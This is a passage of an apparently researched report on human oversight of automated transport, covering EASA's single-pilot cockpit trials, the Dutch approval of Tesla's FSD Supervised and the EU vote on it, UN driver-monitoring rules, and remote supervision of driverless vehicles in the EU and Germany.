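The A320 trial did include sleep. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"*, had planned for ten crews to visit twice, but after ten months of recruiting they had five, who each came once. The pilots arrived at 3:00 a.m. after less than four hours' sleep. At 6:30 the co-pilot went to sleep with electrodes on his face. Two crews completed the full 150-minute rest. For the other three, news that the destination had closed ended the rest after 67 minutes, and an engine fire followed three minutes later.

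In the two undisturbed crews, the co-pilots slept for an average of 99 minutes. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Both captains who flew the full period rated their boredom as high as 6 out of 7. The captains' short night would also have made them tired, and they could not have the coffee or food available on a real flight. Without a comparison group, the researchers could not tell how much of the fatigue came from being alone.

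Crews whose co-pilot had woken about four minutes before the fire reacted almost as quickly as crews whose rest had ended normally, pressing the fire button after an average of 1.0 minute compared with 0.9 minutes. But one of the three newly woken co-pilots judged himself unfit to act, and the captain had to do both jobs. The result is also less reassuring because the trial measured speed, and grogginess usually harms accuracy more.

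### Illness, thin air and toilet breaks

Earlier research that Rutten and colleagues reviewed found that grogginess after waking, or sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. But if a cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask within that time.

The pilot flying could also become ill. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and the slowest took four minutes. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. A camera can measure how long someone's eyelids stay closed, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that might be too late, and many cargo flights have no cabin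 crew.

Toilet breaks were also a serious obstacle. Healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours on average, but the pilot flying would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half. If that pilot had to leave, the only other person able to fly might still be half asleep.

### What EASA concluded

In June 2025 EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, "an equivalent level of safety" between eMCO and two-pilot flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". It named five problems: detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue, sleep inertia, the lack of a cross-check by a second pilot, and physiological needs. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA wanted more research and new technology before going further.

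EASA did not prove eMCO unsafe, because the experiments were too small to estimate the probability of an accident and did not include the manufacturers' new systems. But the burden of proof lies with those who want to remove a pilot, and the manufacturers made their case harder to assess by withholding technical details.

The project produced only a preliminary list of risks for flying with one pilot from take-off to landing. Many of the problems would be worse because there would be no second pilot to wake.

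### The second pilot as a form of oversight

In an airliner, two pilots oversee the automation and check each other. The EU's AI Act applies the same idea to one use of AI, remote biometric identification. Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before police or other users act on it.

A machine that replaced the second pilot would have to do several different jobs:

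| What the second pilot does | What a machine would need to do | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that a colleague is ill or asleep | Detect partial as well as complete incapacitation, in about 90 seconds | Existing instruments are less reliable than a colleague |
| Catches slips, such as a wrong heading | Know the controller's instruction and compare it with what the pilot entered | Possible for some predictable tasks |
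| Questions decisions | Assess weather, runways and failures independently | Pilots suggested such a system, but the trials did not include one |
| Takes over | Keep the aircraft safe until the other pilot is ready | Depends on an autopilot that survives the failure |

Independence is the hardest of these requirements to meet. If a program recommends airports using the same outdated weather report as the pilot, it will confirm the pilot's mistake and make the pilot more certain. A colleague can make the same mistake, but can also notice that there is unusually little radio traffic at Lisbon and ask why.

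The co-pilot who chose Lisbon found his own error while explaining himself. Software might produce some of this effect by asking a pilot to give reasons before an important decision. It would be much harder for software to judge whether the reasons were good, or to keep a tired pilot from answering automatically. Someone would also have to oversee the software, and with one person in the cockpit, that would be the pilot whose work it was meant to check.

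### Can someone who rarely acts step in?

The manufacturers' concept relies on a pilot who does little for two hours and then responds well to an emergency. Laboratory research gives reason to doubt that pilots can do this reliably. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. Pilots have more variety than Mackworth's subjects did, because they can talk to controllers or check the weather. But some captains in the A320 trial said they had moved less and called others less than usual because they were afraid of waking their colleague.

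Research on manual skills is more mixed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental skills involved, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Those are the skills a lone pilot would need most when the automation stops working.

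The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how little time pilots may have to respond to an emergency. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the two co-pilots at the controls let the aircraft stall. The captain returned from his rest about a minute and a half later, but the crew did not recover from the stall, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than three minutes after his return. All 228 people on board died. The accident also shows that a second pilot does not guarantee safety, since two were at the controls throughout.

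Solo flying could also weaken skills over the longer term. Pilots in the A320 trial worried that less experienced colleagues would have fewer chances to learn from senior ones. Simulator training can replace some of this learning, but it cannot easily reproduce hundreds of hours of watching someone else make ordinary decisions.

### Positions and rulemaking at the end of 2026

In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a campaign led by pilots' unions to keep at least two pilots in the cockpit of every passenger aircraft. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Jason Ambrosi, president of the North American pilots' union ALPA, says that two pilots "check each other's work" and that one takes over if the other is incapacitated. The unions also have jobs to protect, but the EASA study supports their argument about cross-checking,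 because the researchers found no adequate replacement for it.

EASA has kept the idea open but put other work first. ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) describes how the agency shifted its rulemaking from eMCO to "Smart Cockpits", and warns that the pressure for smaller crews continues. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. According to FLYER, the ECA regards the idea as stalled for now.

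Under EASA's new plan, systems that reduce workload or monitor a pilot's alertness must first be shown to work with two pilots on board. This is sensible because if a camera doesn't detect that one pilot has fallen asleep, the other pilot will probably notice, and the airline can compare the camera's output with what that pilot saw. But data from these flights cannot show how pilots behave when they are alone. That would still require separate tests with real sleep, a comparison group, and more crews than the five and nine in the first experiments. DLR planned further studies of sleep inertia and ways to shorten it.

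In 2026, the US FAA withdrew exemptions that had allowed one pilot to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets certified for a crew of two. The change took effect on 29 September, according to *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft* (Htin, 2026).

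## Tesla's supervised driving system and the Dutch vehicle authority

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised, steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches. Like a pilot alone at the controls, the driver has no colleague to notice what they miss. Unlike a pilot, the driver needs no special training, and on a city street there may be only a second or two to correct a mistake.

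Engineers call this Level 2 automation, on a scale published by the standards body SAE International. The system controls steering and speed together, but the driver must supervise it continuously and remains responsible. At Level 3 and above, the driver may stop watching under certain conditions, or there may be no driver at all. Such vehicles need a different kind of approval.

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first authority in Europe to approve FSD Supervised. Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to the system, so the driver's role depends mainly on a UN regulation and exemptions from it.

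### The rules on watching the driver

Governments negotiate technical rules for vehicles at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and the EU applies many of them. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers "driver control assistance systems", its name for Level 2 systems. The original version, in force since September 2024, requires the system to be off whenever the car starts. The driver can override the system with the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel, and turning the wheel against it may take no more than 50 newtons, about the force needed to lift five kilograms.

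The car must monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. It tracks the driver's gaze, or head position if it cannot detect the eyes. Looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away. A driver who looks back at the road for 200 milliseconds can count as attentive again, but the manufacturer must have a strategy for drivers who keep glancing away.

If the driver looks away and does not look back, the regulation sets these latest times for a response at speeds above 10 km/h:

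| Time since the driver looked away | What the system must do | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 140 metres |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 220 metres |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 360 metres |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | 500 metres |

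A manufacturer may warn earlier or skip stages. If the driver's hands are off the wheel, the first request to put them back comes after five seconds, or after up to ten if the driver is watching the road. A stronger request follows within ten seconds, and the car begins to stop within another ten. If the car has to begin stopping in this way more than once, the system must stay unavailable until the car is next started.

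The regulation distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver commands, those that the system proposes and the driver confirms, and those that the system starts by itself. The original version left blank the detailed requirements for system-started manoeuvres and for hands-off driving. A UNECE working party endorsed broader rules in January 2026. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council, a Brussels-based organisation that campaigns for safer roads, they allow the system to start manoeuvres with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways, and with hands on the wheel on all roads. Norway welcomed the stricter driver monitoring but warned that the new permissions might bring assistance too close to automated driving, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website about vehicle rules.

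Article 14 demands awareness of automation bias, but the regulation goes further and requires manufacturers to have strategies that avoid over-reliance. UNECE also recognises that better systems worsen the problem, because drivers come to trust them and watch less. But the monitoring detects only physical signs of inattention. UNECE concedes in the regulation's introduction that it cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged, and that no authority can guarantee that drivers will read or understand the manufacturer's instructions.

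Manufacturers must notify the approval authority as soon as practical of any collision that injures someone badly enough to need medical help or sets off an airbag, if the system was on at the time or in the previous five seconds. They must then investigate whether the system contributed. At least once a year they also report the distance driven, the number of times the car had to stop because its driver was unresponsive, and the share of that distance driven with the speed set above the limit. An authority could use these figures to detect poor human oversight before it causes many crashes.

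### Whether drivers notice what they see

Alberto Morando and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed 290 occasions on which drivers switched off Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler assistance system, in ordinary motorway traffic. Drivers looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on than after they had taken over. Among glances downwards or at the central screen that had nothing to do with driving, 22% lasted more than two seconds. Regulation No 171 would not require a warning for any of these glances unless it lasted at least five seconds.

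Warnings change drivers' behaviour, though perhaps not in the intended way. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave 14 people who had never used Autopilot a Tesla for a month. They drove about 12,000 miles with the system on and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. After the first week, drivers responded sooner, so warnings escalated much less often, but the drivers did not become more attentive overall. They had learned how much they could do between warnings. Because the study had only 14 drivers and the system mainly checked for steering wheel movements, its results cannot be used to predict how well a camera-based system would work.

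An experiment led by Trent Victor, then at Volvo Cars, suggests a more serious problem, which is that drivers can watch the road without being ready to act. On a test track, 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable car for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Twenty-one of them, or 28%, crashed while looking at the obstacle. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Many of those who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, though people may feel safer on a test track than on a real road.

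Drivers also need time to take over. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. The simulated system was more automated than Tesla's and did not require constant supervision, so the longest times would be unusual for an attentive Tesla driver and are more relevant to one who has stopped paying attention.

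### NHTSA's investigations of Tesla

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes before closing the investigation in April 2024. It set aside about half, for example because another vehicle was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. At least 13 crashes were fatal and apparently involved foreseeable misuse by the driver.

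NHTSA had enough information on 109 crashes to estimate how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 it was visible for at least five seconds, so most of these drivers had time to react. In the other 50 it was visible for less than five seconds, which is how long Regulation No 171 lets a driver look away before the first compulsory warning. Even a system that met the regulation could therefore have warned some of these drivers too late.

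NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak given how freely people could use the system. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added more warnings. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough, because crashes had continued.

Two later investigations concern FSD itself, and both involve incidents that drivers were supposed to prevent. The first, opened in October 2024, followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The second, opened a year later, followed 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and entering oncoming lanes.

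In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA intervenes afterwards, while European authorities approve vehicles before sale. RDW also stresses that the American and European versions of FSD Supervised use different software and cannot be compared directly. American crashes are therefore limited evidence about the European software, but better evidence about how people supervise such a system.

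### RDW's tests and decision

Tesla and RDW began a joint test programme about 18 months before the decision, according to a statement RDW published during the final review. Tesla publicly tried to hurry the process. In November 2025 it announced a target date of February 2026 and asked its customers to thank RDW. RDW replied that the messages took up its staff's time and would not affect the schedule. Schröder (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD in Europa* that internal e-mails also show Tesla putting pressure on RDW during the assessment.

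RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate on 16 June 2026, describes more than 1,000 test runs by the authority. Testing took more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including busy city streets and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system, and compared test cars with recent Teslas without it. Its data experts checked Tesla's statistical analysis.

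RDW's statements include no results from tests of how ordinary owners behave after weeks of use. By that point, the insurance institute's drivers had adapted to the warnings. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric cars, reports that the test programme included more than 13,000 customer ride-alongs, but a customer in the passenger seat does not supervise the car. If Tesla employees did most of the driving, the results show how well people with training oversee the system.

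The approval allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel if they can take over immediately. Sensors monitor drivers' eyes and check whether their hands are available, and drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention temporarily lose access to the system. RDW calls the decision a European type approval with provisional validity in the Netherlands.

This wording points to Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which allows exemptions for new technology. RDW cites the same article for Ford's hands-off motorway system. According to MarkLines' *Tesla completes final vehicle testing phase for full self-driving (Supervised)*, Tesla said in March that it had filed for approval under Regulation No 171 together with Article 39 exemptions. The legal basis therefore combined the two, with the UN regulation covering the parts of the system that fit it and the exemptions covering the rest. ETSC told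 RDW in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system appeared to go beyond even the forthcoming UN amendments.

RDW has since used its power to supervise the system in service. It requires monthly reports from Tesla, whereas the UN regulation requires yearly ones. RDW can also order further measures.

### The dispute over Tesla's safety figures

Tesla reported in late 2025 that American drivers using FSD Supervised had one major collision per 5.1 million miles, compared with about one per 700,000 miles for US drivers in general. Taken at face value, this would make the system about seven times safer. There are several problems with the comparison:

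- Teslas are newer than the average American car and have automatic emergency braking.
- Drivers choose when to use the system, and may avoid it on the most difficult roads or in bad weather.
- Tesla detects collisions with data from its cars, while the national figure depends on estimates from police reports.
- A collision that the driver prevents does not count, so the figure measures the driver and the system together.

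The last point is no reason to reject a supervised system, since an authority should want to know how the driver and system perform together. But the figure doesn't show how often the driver has to intervene. Adjustments can also change the result considerably. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, found that most of the apparent advantage in Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures disappeared once he accounted for road type.

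Reuters reported in June 2026 that Tesla had supplied its self-published statistics to RDW and to Swedish regulators. Most of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted found fault with the statistics, according to Gore-Langton's *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. RDW denied that Tesla had given it misleading data, according to *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (NL Times, 2026).

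Tesla may well have sent RDW weak statistics that RDW did not rely on. RDW compared recent Teslas in Europe with each other, so older cars did not skew the comparison. Outsiders cannot check whether RDW also allowed for differences in roads, weather and drivers, because it has not published the analysis and treats manufacturers' information as commercially sensitive. ETSC has asked for the evidence.

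RDW has become more cautious. In April, RDW said the system was safer than other driver assistance systems because of its strict monitoring. By June, it was calling the system "at least as safe".

In the June statement, RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It did not define a relevant incident or say how far the cars had driven with the system on. The distance is also short. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so 24 million kilometres of average driving would lead to about 0.1 deaths, and one would expect no deaths with or without the system. In late November RDW said that no relevant incident since April had required it to intervene, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

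### How one national approval can spread

Article 39 belongs to the chapter *New technologies or new concepts* of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's law on vehicle approval. It lets one state act before the others have agreed:

1. The manufacturer explains why its technology is incompatible with existing rules and presents test results to prove that it is at least as safe as those rules require.
2. The national approval authority can grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own state. It must inform the Commission and the other states.
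3. Any other state may accept the provisional approval on its territory by notifying the first authority in writing. It does not have to repeat the tests.
4. The Commission drafts an implementing act on EU-wide authorisation, and the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, made up of the Member States, votes on it. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population.
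5. If the Commission authorises the exemption, the approval becomes valid throughout the EU. The Commission can attach restrictions and must start adapting the ordinary rules to the technology.

Accounts differ on what happens if the vote fails. A rejection would invalidate the national approvals, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). But RDW wrote in 2025 that without a majority the exemption would remain valid in the Netherlands and other states could still adopt it.

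Each account fits a different outcome. Under Article 39, a provisional approval ends six months after the Commission adopts an act refusing authorisation. If a proposal to authorise falls short of the required majority, the Commission has not adopted a refusal, and the provisional approvals continue. The Commission could then revise its proposal or take it to an appeal committee. The majority is a share of all states, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

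Until the system is authorised across the EU, a state that objects can decline to recognise the Dutch approval. After that, it must allow the system unless its authorities find a serious risk or a breach of the rules. In that case, they can demand corrections and provisionally restrict the vehicles if the manufacturer does not make them. The Commission decides whether such national measures are justified.

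### The states' positions before the vote

The Netherlands notified the Commission in April that it would seek EU-wide approval. The committee discussed the system at two meetings without voting, and the next meeting moved from 1 to 7 and then to 15 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. By late November, Prior (2026) counted 12 states in favour, including Italy. They and the main doubters include:

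| State | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | Approved the system on 10 April |
| Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark | Allowed it in the following months |
| Croatia | Questioned it at first, then allowed it |
| Latvia | Became the tenth state to allow it, in October |
| Finland | Recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November |
| Italy | Endorsed it in November |
| Germany | Offered its vote if Tesla changed the name and reduced the speed margin |
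| France | Opposed it in July, announced its own tests in September, and now intends to vote in favour |
| Sweden | Raised doubts about speeding; no announced vote |

Recognition lets a state rely on RDW's work, so twelve states in favour do not amount to twelve independent assessments. An error by RDW could affect drivers in all of them.

The objections improved the system. Drivers could originally let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, although the original version of Regulation No 171 does not allow a system to let the driver set any default margin above the limit. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved a reduction to 10% on 3 November. The margin now also returns to zero whenever the car starts, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*, 2026). A driver who wants to speed must therefore choose to do so on each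 trip, which is closer to the UN rule but still lets the system break the speed limit.

Nieuws.nl's *Tesla wijzigt naam rijassistent na kritiek* (2026) reports that Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October, after years of criticism that the old name suggested a self-driving car. Regulation No 171 prohibits manufacturers from misleading customers about a system's level of automation. The new name may help human oversight, since people who believe a car drives itself have little reason to watch it. Tesla also tightened driver monitoring.

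France had objected to both the speed margin and the monitoring. On 4 December its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced that France would vote in favour. According to Claims Journal, his ministry has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads and a prompt response to drivers' feedback.

If Germany stands by its offer and the 12 states vote as expected, France's support brings the total to 14, one short of the minimum. The population requirement may be harder to meet. Germany, France and Italy have about 47% of the EU's population, and the seven smaller supporters in the table add about nine percentage points. The outcome therefore depends partly on larger states that have not announced a position, such as Spain and Poland. A vote on 15 December is possible but not certain, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

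## Driverless vehicles in the EU, Germany and the United Kingdom

Tesla's system depends on a driver who watches the road, so the law can leave most duties with that driver. A driverless shuttle has nobody on board to brake for a child, decide whether to cross a solid line around a parked van, or answer for running a red light. The law has to give these duties to someone else. EU rules cover the vehicle's design and let each Member State decide whether and where it may drive. Germany gives part of the driver's role to a person in a control room, and the United Kingdom gives most of it to companies.

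### What EU approval covers

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how national authorities approve the driving systems of driverless vehicles. It covers cars, buses, vans and lorries in three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, travelling a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. It does not cover private cars that drive themselves wherever their owners like.

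Some of these vehicles have a driver's seat and a manual mode. They may switch between manual and automated driving only when stationary, so nobody has to take over a moving vehicle at short notice. This avoids the handover problem Bainbridge described, but the vehicle must handle every situation by itself or stop safely.

The EU originally limited registrations to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. The European Commission had planned to write rules for unlimited production by July 2024, but only began to lift the limit in March 2026, starting with valet parking, which takes place at very low speed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical requirements for this use, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), published in June, extended the approval rules to valet parking in vehicles produced in unlimited numbers. Neither regulation lifted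 the limit for shuttles or driverless taxis.

The Commission adopted both regulations before July 2026, when its duty to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account began to apply. The next time it amends the rules on driverless vehicles, it will have to consider Article 14.

### Proving that the vehicle is safe

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The equivalent in the EU regulation is the safety concept. The manufacturer must show that its system poses no more risk to passengers and other road users than a manually driven vehicle doing similar work. This must hold both overall and for each type of situation that matters for safety, so fewer motorway crashes cannot make up for more collisions with cyclists.

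The manufacturer proposes its own acceptance criteria. A footnote in the regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative figure. If 1,500 shuttles each ran for 12 hours a day, they would operate for about 6.6 million hours a year, with 0.7 expected deaths at that rate. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate was no higher, the fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take four and a half years. An approval authority therefore cannot wait for crash statistics and has to judge the manufacturer's argument.

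The authority checks samples of the manufacturer's reasoning and examines whether its tests cover enough situations. It then has the vehicle tested on a track and on the road. These tests include simulated faults, a lost connection and the absence of a remote operator. Simulations can add to the required physical tests but cannot replace them.

The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system, the processes by which it finds and corrects dangers throughout the life of the vehicle. The certificate lasts up to three years, but the authority must withdraw it if it discovers major failings that the manufacturer does not address immediately. This may lead to the withdrawal of the vehicle's approval.

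### The remote intervention operator

EU law allows a manufacturer to include a remote intervention operator in its safety concept but does not require one. This person, who is outside the vehicle, may do the following when it is safe:

- switch the driving system on or off, or restart it;
- ask the vehicle to make a safe stop;
- confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle proposes;
- after a safe stop, ask the vehicle to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h;
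- change the route or the stops;
- help passengers.

The operator may not drive. The driving system steers and brakes, even when acting on the operator's request. The vehicle must have cameras that show the operator its interior and surroundings, an audiovisual link for passengers, and powered doors that the operator can open. The manufacturer describes the operator's role in a manual, but the regulation sets no minimum qualification and no maximum number of vehicles per operator.

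Passengers must also be able to request a stop. The vehicle should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, it stops from 50 km/h in about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. Where the safety concept includes no operator, only passengers can oversee the vehicle in real time, so a delivery vehicle with no passengers would have no real-time human oversight. Even when passengers are aboard, they have no training and limited information.

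Once vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must notify the authorities and the European Commission without delay of serious collisions, such as those in which someone needs medical help or an airbag inflates. It has one month to report problems it needs to correct, including cases in which a vehicle drove outside its operational design domain or failed to reach a safe stop. It reports lost connections, and calls to the remote operator after major failures, only once a year. An authority might therefore learn very late that operators are overloaded, unless the overload contributes to a crash.

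### The UN regulation and safety management

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UNECE body that adopts vehicle rules, voted for the first international regulation on driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) also described the rules as adopted, but they are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation No 185 on 30 July. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months. The forum also voted on a parallel global technical regulation, which suits countries without type approval, such as the United States.

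According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers may determine that level from data on human drivers, a description of how such a driver would behave, or both. This flexibility is reasonable for a new technology, but it makes different manufacturers' safety cases hard to compare.

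Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the safety management system must cover everything from development to monitoring after sale, and that authorities audit it. Under the draft guidance, an authority would check that the manufacturer's safety policy acknowledges the technology's risks, defines who is responsible for safety and gives evidence of the company's commitment. The manufacturer would also have to manage the qualifications of people whose decisions affect safety, keep training plans up to date and maintain channels for sharing safety information. It is much harder for an auditor to find out whether engineers feel free to use such a channel when a launch date is approaching than to confirm that it exists.

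The draft is vague about remote human oversight. In April 2026, WMG, a research and education group at the University of Warwick, found that the draft refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one, remote termination. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists WMG's proposal that a later version distinguish monitoring, assistance and intervention. Without such definitions, a manufacturer could promise "remote support" whether its staff watch the vehicles or wait for a call.

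In October the European Commission proposed further amendments, including an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A human driver's mistake usually involves one vehicle, but a faulty software update could stop hundreds at once, which would all need help from the same control room.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. Each vehicle must have a natural person as its technical supervisor. This person exercises human oversight and, despite the title, is not a public official. The vehicle must be able to drive without the supervisor constantly watching it, and the act does not limit how many vehicles one supervisor may look after.

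A more detailed regulation of 2022, the AFGBV, sets the supervisor's qualifications. They include a driving licence for the class of vehicle and a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's diploma in a relevant field. The manufacturer must offer training in how the vehicle works and what the supervisor has to do. Authorities can ask the vehicle's keeper, normally the company that runs it, for the supervisor's name and proof of qualifications. These requirements are far more specific than Article 26 of the AI Act, which only requires "necessary competence". But an engineering degree doesn't guarantee that someone can quickly judge a traffic situation from camera images.

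Suppose a delivery van is blocking a shuttle's lane, and the shuttle could pass only by crossing a solid line. The shuttle may not cross the line on its own initiative. It has to stop in a safe place with its hazard lights on, propose a manoeuvre to the supervisor and send the data needed to judge it. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the data are sufficient and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The shuttle then carries it out by itself.

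In other cases, the supervisor may choose the manoeuvre. If the vehicle cannot interpret a police officer's hand signals, for example, the supervisor could instruct it to turn into a side street. The vehicle must check the instruction first. If following it would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse and move to a safe stop or remain in one. The vehicle can therefore override the supervisor, in addition to the human override that Article 14 requires. This makes sense when the supervisor is watching a screen several kilometres away, because the vehicle's sensors may detect a cyclist whom the supervisor has missed. If the sensors have also missed the cyclist, the supervisor will probably not know, because the vehicle supplies most of the supervisor's information.

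The supervisor must deactivate the driving function immediately when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. The vehicle stops safely by itself when it is deactivated or loses its radio connection. The supervisor and the passengers can also deactivate it at any other time, but the supervisor is only required to do so after a signal from the vehicle. Like EASA's remote oversight of aircraft, this arrangement is therefore weakest when a failure triggers no signal.

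Whenever a vehicle makes a safe stop, the supervisor must immediately contact the passengers and take the measures needed to protect traffic. One person could do this for a single shuttle, but perhaps not for 20 that stop in the same thunderstorm. The keeper must ensure that someone fulfils the supervisor's duties, so it would need enough staff to handle many stops at once. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom objects to another duty, to clear a stopped vehicle from the road at once, and asks for a practical interpretation in line with the rules for conventional vehicles.

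Germany has little experience of how this arrangement works in regular service. On 27 April 2026 the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) told the Bundestag's research service that no vehicle in the country held an operating permit for Level 4, the SAE level at which a vehicle can handle its own failures within a defined area (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026). Driverless technology was on the road in many German cities, but in trials, for which the KBA issues separate testing permits.

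### Who pays after a crash in Germany

The keeper of a vehicle is liable for injuries and damage even when not at fault, and the victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. A technical defect does not normally release the keeper from this liability. For automated vehicles, the maximum liability for injury and death is €10 million, twice the usual limit.

The law presumes that an ordinary driver is at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. This presumption does not apply to the technical supervisor, so a victim who sues the supervisor must prove negligence. This is fair to an employee who may have had only a few seconds to decide and a poor image to go on. It also means victims will usually claim from the insurer.

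The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but according to the Bundestag's research service, it often lacks the data to prove a software fault. A new EU directive on product liability, which Member States must write into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product and makes defects easier to prove in complex cases. Article 2(2) of the AI Act exempts makers of autonomous driving systems from the Act's strict documentation duties because vehicle law is in Section B. The research service overlooks this exemption when it states that those duties apply to them.

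### A shuttle's route from approval to the street

German law separates approval of the vehicle from approval of the area where it operates. The KBA grants an operating permit if the vehicle meets the technical requirements and the manufacturer makes a binding declaration that it does. Each of the 16 states chooses an authority to approve operating areas, except on federal motorways, where the federally owned motorway company approves them. Under the AFGBV, as reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, the states' authorities are responsible for everything that the regulation does not expressly assign to the KBA. The transport ministry published guidelines for assessing operating areas in 2024 to make decisions more uniform, but they are only recommendations.

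In a hypothetical example, a French company builds a 12-seat shuttle, and a municipal bus company wants to run it between a German railway station and a hospital. These decisions come first:

| Decision | Who takes it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for safety management | French approval authority | The manufacturer can manage safety over the shuttle's lifetime |
| Type approval of the driving system and the whole vehicle | French approval authority | The design meets EU rules, for up to 1,500 registrations a year |
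| Operating permit | KBA | The shuttle meets German requirements, including those on the technical supervisor |
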